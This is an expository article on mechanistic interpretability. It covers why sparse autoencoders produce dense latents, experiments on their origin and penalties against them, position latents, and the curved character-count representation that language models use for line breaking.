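# Dense latents and non-sparse structure in language models

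## Sparse dictionaries and what they leave unexplained

Sparse dictionaries come from mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse engineer the computations inside neural networks. They describe a language model's internal state as a sum of a few active features out of many thousands, and the description helps a human reader mainly because the sum is short. A dense latent is a dictionary entry that is active on a large share of the text the model reads; the usual threshold is 10%. Dense latents are hard to describe this way, as is any computation that involves too many parts at once for a short list to explain it. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that dense latents persist and often track real signals in the model, which suggests that they are not merely side effects of training.

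### How a transformer processes text

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and output a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all are transformers, which look up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so at any depth the vector equals the token's embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

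A layer consists of an attention sublayer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer. Attention moves information between tokens. Each of several attention heads assigns weights to the current token and the tokens before it, reads a linear projection of their residual streams, and adds the weighted sum to the current token's stream. The MLP works on each token separately: it maps the vector linearly to a wide set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and maps the result back. For the vector x of one token, a layer computes

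x′ = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score per token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

All layers communicate through the residual stream. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. The stream's individual coordinates also need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Anyone interpreting the stream therefore has to find the meaningful directions first.

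### Directions and superposition

Under the linear representation hypothesis, as stated in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), each feature of the input has a direction in activation space, and when several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. The best-known example is from word embeddings, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

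*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent on a circle. The weak form is so loose that it is hard to refute. Test results can also depend on how the experimenter defines the feature. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes (simple classifiers that read a single direction) told black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but their accuracy reached 99% when they had to tell the current player's stones from the opponent's. Sparse dictionaries assume the hypothesis, since they can only add up directions.

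A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. It has room for exponentially many that are almost at right angles, and superposition is the use of such directions to represent more features than there are dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in a very small network, which *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) restates in two equations. A matrix W compresses the feature vector f into a shorter vector x, and the network tries to recover the features from it:

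x = W f

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀ x + b)

The ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With five features and two dimensions, what the network stored depended on how often the features were present. When they were dense, it stored the two most important features in separate dimensions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, where each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

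The pentagon also shows why this works only for sparse features. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others 144 degrees. If one feature is present with strength 1, the readings are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each neighbour and −0.81 for the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative bias removes the 0.31s. If two non-neighbouring features are present together, the reading for each is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the reading for the absent feature between them is 0.62, so the network's output is wrong. Such interference is tolerable if features rarely coincide. A feature that is present on most inputs would interfere most of the time, so superposition gives no reason to expect it to share its dimension with others.

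### Sparse autoencoders

Superposition would explain why single neurons are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If the real units are directions that outnumber the dimensions, interpreting an activation means recovering a long list of feature values from a short vector. This is generally impossible, because many lists produce the same vector, but it becomes possible when nearly all the values are zero. Recovering such a sparse list is the classic problem of compressed sensing.

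Bricken and colleagues therefore looked for a large set of directions that could approximate each activation as a constant plus a weighted sum of a few directions. They studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and learned dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions. Unlike any single neuron, one direction responded mainly to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which that direction was active.

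The tool they used is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few active entries of a large dictionary. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, it consists of an encoder and a decoder:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is an activation with n coordinates, f(x) is a list of M non-negative numbers, with M much larger than n, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each entry of f(x) is a latent. Its value is the latent's activation on that token, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction it writes. Training minimises a loss with two parts,

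loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

where the first part is the squared reconstruction error, S is a penalty for using many latents, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two.

The activation function σ determines which latents are active. Early SAEs used ReLU and penalized the sum of all activations (the L1 norm). This sum falls when fewer latents are active, but also when the active ones are smaller, so training pushes activations below their correct values. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this shrinkage with TopK, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. TopK needs no penalty because k directly fixes the number of active latents. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, setting values below it to zero and leaving values above it unchanged. Its penalty is the number of active latents. This number does not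 change when a threshold moves slightly, so ordinary gradient descent cannot adjust the thresholds. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead train them with an estimate of the gradient of the average loss.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) also uses JumpReLU in its public collection of dictionaries, each with up to a million latents, for Google's Gemma 3 models. It adds a second penalty on latents that fire often.

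### A worked example

Take an activation with four coordinates, x = (3, 4, 4, 3), and a dictionary of six latents. For simplicity, let all biases and the average activation over the dataset be zero. Suppose the encoder produces 5, 4, 0.6, −0.2, −1 and −3 before the activation function. ReLU leaves three latents active. TopK with k = 2 leaves two, as does JumpReLU with every threshold at 1.

With two active latents, let the first write the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) and the second (0, 0, 1, 0). The reconstruction is

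x̂ = 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) + 4 × (0, 0, 1, 0) = (3, 4, 4, 0)

The error term is the difference between the activation and its reconstruction, x − x̂ = (0, 0, 0, 3). Its squared length is 9, and the squared length of x is 9 + 16 + 16 + 9 = 50. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the ratio of the two, 9/50 = 0.18. Over a real dataset, FVU is the average squared error divided by the average squared error from always guessing the average activation.

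Suppose also that the fourth coordinate carries a quantity that has a value at every token. A seventh latent writing (0, 0, 0, 1) would eliminate the error, but it would be active on nearly every token. With a penalty of λ per active latent, adding this latent lowers the training loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than λ on average over the tokens where it is active. Otherwise the quantity stays in the error term, however simple it is.

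### Measuring a dictionary

L0 is the average number of latents active per token, and activation density is the fraction of tokens on which a given latent is active. L0 equals the sum of the densities of all the latents, so a latent that is always active contributes as much to L0 as a thousand latents that each fire on one token in a thousand. In dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06% of latents, or fewer than 80, fired on more than 10% of tokens. Even this few can make up a significant share of L0, which was below 100 in these dictionaries. For example, 70 latents with a density of 20% would contribute 14.

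FVU treats all errors of the same size alike, although some of them hardly affect what the model predicts. Researchers therefore also run the model with the reconstruction in place of the original activation and measure its cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines loss recovered as

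1 − (loss with reconstruction − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

where "loss with zeros" is the loss after replacing the activation with the zero vector. A perfect dictionary scores 100%, and one that always outputs zero scores 0%.

This scale makes the dictionary look better than it is, because deleting the residual stream wrecks the model. If the original loss is 2, the loss with zeros is 12 and the loss with the reconstruction is 2.2, the score is 98%. But an increase of 0.2 can make a language model much worse. Gao and colleagues' dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss by this measure, but with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Their curves of error against dictionary size also fitted much better with a constant term, a hint that some error might remain at any size.

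A dictionary can also score well on sparsity and reconstruction without being a good explanation. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, treats the trade-off between the two as necessary but not sufficient for judging a dictionary. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an infinitely wide dictionary gives every possible activation its own latent. Such a dictionary would explain nothing, even though it would reconstruct perfectly with one active latent per token.

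### From states to computations

An SAE describes a model's state at one place but does not show how the model computed it. Tracing how a latent before an MLP affects a latent after it requires going through the MLP's neurons, and the result holds only for the input at hand. A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure as an SAE, but it learns to reproduce the MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, show that with transcoders, the direct effect of an earlier latent on a later one at the same token is the earlier latent's activation multiplied by the dot product of the direction it writes and the direction the later latent reads. This dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. Using transcoders seems to sacrifice little interpretability.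 In a blind comparison of 50 random latents of each type, Dunefsky et al. judged 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents interpretable.

A cross-layer transcoder extends the idea to the whole model. Each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used one to replace every MLP in an 18-layer model. This "replacement model" agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50% of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

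To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the error terms back in, which makes the output match exactly. They then draw a graph of which latents influenced which, where the error terms appear as error nodes that affect other nodes but have no inputs and no interpretation. The graph is still informative on many prompts. One exception was a request for malware, disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, which the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The method also holds attention weights fixed, so the graphs show what information moved from one token to another but not why it moved.

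Error nodes and fixed attention both belong to the unexplained remainder, the part of a model's activations or behaviour that a decomposition does not account for. Some of the remainder may consist of rare features that a larger dictionary would pick up. Non-sparse structure poses a different problem. It can be a single signal active at nearly every token or a computation spread over very many parts, and either can occur without the other. A method that rewards sparsity may miss such structure, split it into pieces that mean little on their own, or describe it only at a length that defeats the purpose of a short explanation.

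## Latents that fire on many tokens and where they come from

Researchers found dense latents while trying to improve sparse autoencoders. When they plotted the activation density of every latent in a dictionary, a few were active on 10% to 50% of tokens. Evidence, mostly from Google's Gemma 2 models, counts against the natural suspicion that the training method produced these latents. Researchers still disagree about whether training should suppress them.

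### Why dense latents looked like a fault

The number of dense latents depends on the kind of SAE, which is one reason to suspect that they come from the training method. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU and TopK SAEs with gated SAEs, in which a separate gate selects the active latents and training penalises the sum of their activations. On the same activations from Gemma 2 9B, the JumpReLU and TopK SAEs consistently had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens. If dense latents reflected something in the model, we would expect every good SAE to contain them. The difference was less clear at a threshold of 1%, where gated SAEs had about as many latents as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more when L0 was high. Gated SAEs may therefore describe the same signals with latents of lower density.

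The share of latents firing on more than 10% of tokens also depended on sparsity, falling close to zero in the sparsest dictionaries, which reconstructed worst. At the other extreme, Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries for GPT-2 small with 512 active latents per token, not far below the 768 dimensions of the model's residual stream. With so many active latents, reconstruction becomes trivial, and the dictionary can work like an ordinary change of coordinates in which most coordinates are always in use. Many latents became extremely dense, and single latents became worse at picking out known properties of the text.

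Dense latents were also hard to interpret. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) lists several "hyperactive" latents that fire on more than 90% of tokens. One was automatically labeled as being about mentions of climate change, yet it fires on over 96% of tokens. This may be because such labels are based mainly on the passages where a latent is most active, so they don't describe what it does on other tokens. Automatic scoring can also make dense latents look easier to interpret than they are. Gao and colleagues explained latents by the token patterns that activate them, and dense latents scored well because a pattern that matches nearly every token is nearly always right. So neither a bad label nor a good score is strong evidence about whether a dense latent corresponds to something in the model.

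### What an L0 penalty leaves free

Let ωᵢ be the density of latent i, M the number of latents and ω̄ their mean density. Averaged over the training data, the L0 penalty is

λ (ω₁ + ω₂ + … + ω_M) = λ M ω̄

In *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, part of a research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) point out that the sparsity penalty depends only on the mean density of the latents, so it is the same whether all latents fire rarely or a few fire very often and the rest a little less. The same argument applies to TopK, where k fixes the number of active latents and therefore their mean density.

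If all latents in a dictionary with 131,072 latents and an L0 of 60 were equally dense, each would fire on about one token in 2,200. If 20 of them instead had a density of 0.3, they would account for 20 × 0.3 = 6 of the 60 latents active on an average token. The other latents would account for the remaining 54, so each would fire on about one token in 2,400 on average. The sparsity penalty would be the same in both cases. The 20 dense latents would make up 0.015% of the dictionary and 10% of the L0, but the others would fire only slightly less often.

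A latent that encodes a strong signal present on every token easily reduces the error by enough to outweigh its penalty. A latent that blends many rarer features with no latents of their own might do the same. So the form of the penalty explains why training allows dense latents, but not what they represent.

It is less clear why gated SAEs have fewer high-frequency latents. In a discussion of *JumpReLU SAEs + Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one of the developers guessed that replacing the L0 penalty in JumpReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty would remove these latents, since gated SAEs behave roughly like JumpReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. The team had not checked this.

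### Removing the dense subspace

Sun and colleagues tested whether the training method creates dense latents by itself or whether they come from particular directions in the residual stream, using layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last layer. If they come from particular directions, they should disappear when those directions are removed, whereas if the training method alone creates them, they should appear regardless of what the activations contain.

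They first trained a TopK dictionary on a billion tokens of web text and picked out its dense latents. The directions of these latents span a subspace of the residual stream. Sun and colleagues removed the part of every activation that lay in this subspace,

x′ = x − P x

where P is the projection onto the subspace, and trained a new dictionary on what was left. For comparison, they picked an equally large set of latents that were not dense, removed their subspace from the original activations instead, and trained a third dictionary. They did all this at two dictionary sizes, 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and measured the densities on 100 million tokens from a different collection of web text.

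At both sizes, the dictionary trained without the dense subspace had far fewer dense latents than the original. It also had far fewer than the comparison dictionary, so removing an arbitrary set of latents does not have the same effect. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper from the same line of work, made the stronger claim that no new dense latents appeared after the ablation.

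The experiment makes it very unlikely that training produces dense latents regardless of the data. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that training puts dense latents on whatever directions vary most. The comparison matched the number of latents but not the variance removed, and latents that fire often probably account for much more of the variance than the same number of rare ones. A comparison that removed the same amount of variance from other directions would have separated the two explanations.

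Sun and colleagues also compared dense latents with the top principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Their fuller study only partly confirmed an earlier workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, which had reported that dense latents align with principal directions of variance. Two latents consistently reconstructed most of the first component, but the other dense latents had little of their length in that component or even in the top five. In layer 12, changing the dictionary's size or its L0 neither removed the latents that followed the first component nor added many more.

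The choice of layer also limits the result, because the last two layers of Gemma 2 2B have more dense latents than the middle ones, and some kinds rarely occur in earlier layers. The ablation does not show that dense latents in the middle of the model would also disappear.

### Antipodal pairs

Most dense latents have a partner that points in almost exactly the opposite direction. The reason is that a latent's activation cannot be negative, while many quantities in the residual stream can be. Suppose a signal s, positive on some tokens and negative on others, lies along a direction d. One latent can cover only half of its range, but two can cover all of it:

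ReLU(s) d + ReLU(−s) (−d) = s d

If s is 3, the first latent has the value 3 and the second is off, so the pair outputs 3d. If s is −2, the first is off and the second has the value 2, so the pair outputs −2d. The two are never active together, and *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* observed the same in real dictionaries. If s is positive on 60% of tokens and negative on 40%, the latents have densities of 0.6 and 0.4. With JumpReLU, both densities are somewhat lower, because values of s near zero fall below the thresholds.

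Sun and colleagues measured this pairing with an antipodality score. Let eᵢ be the direction that latent i reads in the encoder and dᵢ the direction it writes in the decoder. The score of latent i is

max over all j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. If a latent has a partner whose two similarities to it are both −0.95, the product is about 0.90. Two near-duplicates with similarities of 0.95 would get the same score, so Sun and colleagues looked at the similarities separately. Scores close to 1 occurred only where both were close to −1.

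The score rose strongly with density, and most dense latents scored above 0.9, particularly those that fired on more than 30% of tokens. The same trend appeared in a TopK dictionary for GPT-2 small and in both TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, making it the most widely replicated of these results. It suggests that dense latents have a consistent function, since we would not expect a haphazard mixture to be paired with its mirror image. But it shows only that the dictionary tracks a signed quantity, and other experiments are needed to test whether the model uses that quantity.

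If a dictionary has 40 dense latents, all in pairs, they describe only about 20 dense directions. Pairing also means that the dense latents in the ablation probably spanned fewer dimensions than the equally large comparison set, so ablating the comparison set may have removed more dimensions but less variance.

*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that dense latents are unusually similar in direction to the decoder's bias, the constant vector added to every reconstruction. This would make sense if the bias supplied the typical value along a dense direction and the pair of latents recorded how far each token departs from that value.

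*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats the pairs as a waste of dictionary space and proposes latents that can be active with either sign. A single latent could then represent "pressure too high" with positive values and "pressure too low" with negative ones. Merging a pair would replace two latents with one denser latent. In the example above, the densities of 0.6 and 0.4 would become 1. The number of dense latents therefore depends partly on the design of the dictionary, even if the signal in the model is the same.

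### Stability across seeds, training and layers

Training the same dictionary twice with different random starting weights usually gives somewhat different latents. According to *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, the individual dense latents change from one run to the next, but the subspace they span stays much the same. One would expect this if several signals were present nearly all the time.

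If two signals are present on every token, a dictionary can represent them with one latent each, or with one latent for their sum and another for their difference. Both versions reconstruct the signals perfectly with two active latents per token, so training doesn't favor either. If the signals are rare, training favors the first version, because when only one signal is present, the first needs one active latent and the second needs two. Sparsity can therefore identify the right directions for rare signals but not for signals that are always present.

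Sun and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that dense latents may span the right subspace without lining up with the signals the model uses. For example, latents that track position in a sentence are hard to distinguish from those that track position in a paragraph. A label for a single dense latent may therefore describe a mixture of signals, and another training run could produce a different mixture.

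Dense latents also appear early in training. In all the dictionaries of the ablation experiment, the number of latents firing on more than 10% of tokens levelled off within roughly the first 100,000 steps and then stayed stable. This rules out stopping training too soon, or noise late in training, as the cause. The training objective could still be the cause, because a flaw in it would have the same effect however long training went on.

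The dense subspace changes with depth. Sun and colleagues compared layers using the principal angles between their dense subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to those already matched, and so on. A median angle near 0° means the subspaces largely coincide, and one near 90° means they have little in common. For latents with densities above 0.2 in Gemma 2 2B, layers 0 to 4 shared one dense subspace, layers 10 to 22 shared another, and the last few layers differed sharply from all earlier layers. The pattern was the same but weaker at the usual threshold of 0.1.

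Dense latents in the early layers mostly reflect the token and its position, those in the middle layers reflect what the text is about, and those in the final layers affect the model's output. Dense latents' share of the dictionary was stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rose in the last two layers. In the first few layers, the number of latents firing on just over 5% or 10% of tokens jumped briefly, with no such jumps at 20% or 30%. Sun and colleagues attributed these jumps to chance variation in training.

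As a check, they compared sets of 100 randomly chosen non-dense latents from each layer and found median angles near 90° for every pair of layers, so the overlap between dense subspaces is not something any 100 latents would show. But this check doesn't show whether sparse features persist less from layer to layer than dense ones do, because with 100 latents drawn at random from about 16,000 in each layer, a feature that persisted would rarely be in both samples.

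### A penalty on frequent latents

If the L0 penalty allows dense latents because it ignores the spread of densities, a penalty that depends on the spread should discourage them. Smith and colleagues replaced it with

λ Σ ωᵢ (1 + ωᵢ/ω₀)

where the sum runs over all latents and ω₀ is a density chosen in advance. For a latent much rarer than ω₀, the bracket is close to 1 and the penalty is almost the same as before. At ω₀ it is twice as high, and beyond that it grows roughly with the square of the density. In the earlier example, with ω₀ = 0.1, each latent of density 0.3 now costs 0.3 × (1 + 3) = 1.2. The 20 dense latents together cost 24 instead of 6, while a latent that fires on one token in 2,400 costs only 0.4% more.

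A simpler penalty on the squared densities would also have discouraged dense latents. But it penalizes very rare latents too little, which produces a dictionary with neither very frequent nor very rare latents. The linear term avoids this.

The team trained dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, with ω₀ set to 0.1 or 0.01. The new penalty largely eliminated latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens and left the rest of the distribution much the same, especially with ω₀ = 0.1. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had warned earlier that removing dense latents might lower JumpReLU's accuracy towards that of gated SAEs. At a given L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the ordinary JumpReLU penalty but still compared well with TopK and gated SAEs.

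To test whether the dictionaries had become easier to interpret, the team asked a language model to explain each latent and then predict, from the explanation, how active the latent would be on given passages. A latent's score was the rank correlation between predicted and actual activations. Researchers usually average these scores over all latents equally, which hides low scores among the dense ones. Suppose the 20 dense latents in the example score 0 and all the others score 0.8. The ordinary average is still 0.80. If each latent is weighted by its density, the average drops to 0.72, because a tenth of the latents active on a typical token are dense ones that score 0.

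The equal-weight averages showed no clear pattern. With frequency weighting, the new penalty tended to do better than the ordinary one, though gated SAEs seemed to score best at low L0. The team could not explain why, beyond a certain L0, dictionaries with the new penalty became more interpretable as more latents were active, while other types became less so. Interpretability generally fell as density rose, but some latents were both frequent and interpretable even with the new penalty.

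### Removing dense latents or splitting them

A better score does not show that the dictionary describes the model better. Smith and colleagues themselves suggested that the penalty might merely divide each dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret, "effectively sweeping the problem under the rug". The formula rewards such splitting whether or not the pieces correspond to anything in the model. When ω₀ is 0.1, a single latent of density 0.3 has a penalty of 1.2. If three latents write the same direction and divide its tokens equally, their total penalty is 3 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.6, and for 30 such latents it is 0.33. The ordinary L0 penalty is 0.3 in all three cases.

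A commenter on the post also argued that if dense latents are the axes of a subspace that is always in use, or parts of a feature with several dimensions, splitting them makes the dictionary a less accurate description of the model even as its interpretability scores improve. The commenter added that the penalty has no principled basis, whereas ordinary sparsity penalties at least relate to how briefly one can describe an activation. The developers agreed that harmful splitting was plausible, but defended makeshift training methods in general, as long as the evaluation measures what one cares about. The commenter replied that automatic interpretability scores do not reliably measure that.

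Sun and colleagues agree with the critics, arguing that their results challenge attempts to remove dense latents through the training loss. They would prefer methods that can find features without requiring sparsity. Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both the penalty and the study that criticises it. Smith and colleagues had offered the penalty as an idea for others to build on. One of their doubts was that dense latents might be meaningful directions that nobody could interpret yet. They had also not tested the new dictionaries on practical tasks such as steering a model.

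Google DeepMind nevertheless used this approach for the second penalty in Gemma Scope 2. McDougall and colleagues found that an aggressive version of the penalty could eliminate all latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. In their dictionaries for the 1-billion-parameter model, latents that fired more often were again slightly less interpretable.

A low count of dense latents is not evidence that Gemma 3 lacks dense directions, because the penalty would lower the count even if the model had them. Repeating the ablation on Gemma 3 would require dictionaries trained without the penalty. One could also measure how well a dictionary reconstructs the dense subspace with and without the penalty. If the reconstruction stays good when the penalty is added, rarer latents now represent that subspace, but if it gets worse, the signal has moved into the error term.

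Suppressing or keeping every dense latent could be a mistake, because some may carry real signals and others may not. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents they studied. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features, but they had no reliable way to distinguish these from truly dense signals.

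## Position, word class and spelling signals

Some of the dense latents that Sun and colleagues could explain track how far a token is from the start of the text, whether it is a content word, or which letter the next token begins with. Sun and colleagues looked for these latents in public dictionaries of about 16,000 latents per layer for Gemma 2 2B, using a separate automatic test for each type.

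### Distance from a boundary

Sun and colleagues looked for latents that track position by running the model on 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each. For every dense latent, they projected the residual stream onto the direction the latent writes. They then compared this projection with the distance from the start of the text, from the last newline (a proxy for the start of the paragraph) and from the last full stop (a proxy for the start of the sentence). They used the projection instead of the latent's activation because the activation is zero below a threshold, while the direction may carry the position at every token.

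They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if one quantity always rises with the other, −1 if it always falls, and near 0 if there is no such trend. They counted a latent as a position latent if its correlation was above 0.4 or below −0.4. This criterion is loose, since at 0.4 the ranking by distance accounts for only 16% of the variance in the ranking by projection. But the latents beyond the cutoff were distinct from the rest, and examples confirmed what they track. One latent in layer 5 responds to the beginnings of paragraphs. It did not respond to extra newlines that the researchers inserted for formatting, so it seems to track real paragraph breaks.

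Latents for sentence and paragraph position are common only before layer 10, while latents for distance from the start of the text occur throughout the model. It makes sense for a model to keep this information at every token. A full stop is much less likely after two words of a sentence than after thirty, and because token probabilities sum to 1, a change in its probability affects all the others. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model therefore stores position in a consistent direction, which the dictionary then learns. Their evidence is correlational, since they did not change the position signal to see whether the model's predictions changed.

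Earlier researchers had already found "position neurons" in GPT-2's MLPs, and these neurons resemble the latents for distance from the start of the text. Gao and colleagues had also noticed that the densest latents in their GPT-2 small dictionaries recurred across dictionaries. One was active on about 40% of tokens, mostly late in the text, and another on about 35%, mostly early.

Spearman's correlation detects only signals that mostly rise or mostly fall. A latent that is active only in the middle of a text would score near zero, even if it tracked position perfectly.

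### A running count of characters

Some latents each cover part of a range. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text with a fixed line width. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The word "tin" and the space before it would bring the line to 46 characters, so the word fits. "Aluminum" and its space would bring it to 51, so the model should predict a newline instead. To get this right, the model needs the number of characters so far, the line width and the length of the next word, but its input is a list of token IDs, which don't include the tokens' lengths.

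Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped a collection of prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model predicted the newlines with high probability at every width. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 explained 98.5% of the variance in the line's character count. When the researchers averaged the residual stream after layer 2 over all tokens with the same count, the 150 averages lay on a twisting curve rather than along a single direction. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance among the averages, and in the first three the curve looked like a helix.

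The researchers call such a curve a manifold. It has one intrinsic dimension, because a single number gives the position along it, but it bends through several dimensions of the residual stream. A curve stores 150 counts better than a straight line because it can keep neighbouring counts apart while all the vectors have similar lengths. If the counts were evenly spaced along a straight line, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1, and the transformer's normalisation steps would remove most of the differences in length.

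The researchers found the curve using a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that covers several layers at once. Ten of its 10 million features responded to the character count, each over its own range. The ranges overlapped and widened at higher counts. At most counts two features were active, and their relative strengths gave the position between them. The researchers could closely reconstruct the 150 averages from these ten features alone, with slight kinks near the features' own directions.

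If about two of the ten features are active at a time, each is active on about a fifth of the tokens in wrapped text on average, while the subspace as a whole is in use at every token. A dictionary can therefore divide an always-present variable among several latents of moderate density, whose density depends on how many latents represent the variable. Dictionaries of three sizes learned features with very similar ranges, although some features split further according to line width. If larger dictionaries had instead cut the curve into ever finer pieces, that would have affected how reconstruction improves with dictionary size.

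### From the count to the line break

The curve also makes it easy to compare the count with the line width. Take the simplest curve, a circle on which the count i has the position

c(i) = (cos ωi, sin ωi)

for some constant ω. A rotation by the angle ωε turns c(i) into c(i + ε). The dot product with the vector for a line width k is then

c(i + ε) · c(k) = cos(ω(k − i − ε))

The dot product is largest when exactly ε characters remain (k − i = ε). If the count i and the width k were represented as numbers on a straight line, the dot product would be proportional to i × k, which grows with both and has no peak where they are close. A single circle gives a broad peak, and adding circles with higher frequencies narrows it. The real curve is close to such a combination of circles, since circular components explained at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of the best possible components.

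Some attention heads, called "boundary heads", compare the current line's character count with the line width. The model stores the width at the newline tokens, and these heads attend from the current token to the previous newline when the line is nearly full. In the residual stream, the directions for count and width are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After the head's query and key matrices transform them, the similarity is close to 1 when the count is slightly below the width.

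The model has several boundary heads, each with a different offset. One head alone would give about the same output with 5 characters remaining as with 17, but the sum of the heads' outputs distinguishes all the distances that matter. Late in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next token are represented in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the token fits on the line from those where it does not. Such a boundary, fitted to average activations, predicted the newlines in real text with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction.

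Computing the character count takes more components than using it, and no single head does it alone. In layer 0, each important head attends to the previous newline for the first few tokens of a line and then spreads its attention over recent tokens. This gives a rough estimate of the number of tokens in the line, which the head converts to characters at about four per token and corrects if the tokens are unusually long or short. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, and only the sum over several heads forms the curve that describes the count. Five heads in layer 0 gave an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers gave 0.97.

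Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the curve. Removing the curve's subspace greatly increased the loss when the next token was a newline and had little effect otherwise. Replacing the count within the six dimensions changed where the model broke the line. Knowing the mechanism also helped them disrupt it. Some of the counting heads attend to the characters "@@", which mark a new section in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew the heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

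This is much stronger evidence than the correlations for Gemma's position latents, but it took a great deal of work on one task. The researchers first looked for the mechanism with probes alone and made little progress, because they did not know that the model represents character count and line width separately. They learned this from the sparse features. But describing the mechanism through features alone requires many pieces and interactions, which the researchers call a "complexity tax". Describing it as a curve reduces this complexity.

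Llama-3.1-8B represents the count in a similar way. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found a helix in layer 5, where three dimensions held 96.8% of the variance among the averages. Removing these dimensions sharply increased the line-breaking error, while removing three random ones did not. The researchers then trained the model to bring its activations closer to an ideal helix, without training on its output, and the average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Copying only the improved helix into the original model reduced the error only slightly, to 12.9, so most of the benefit came from changes outside the helix.

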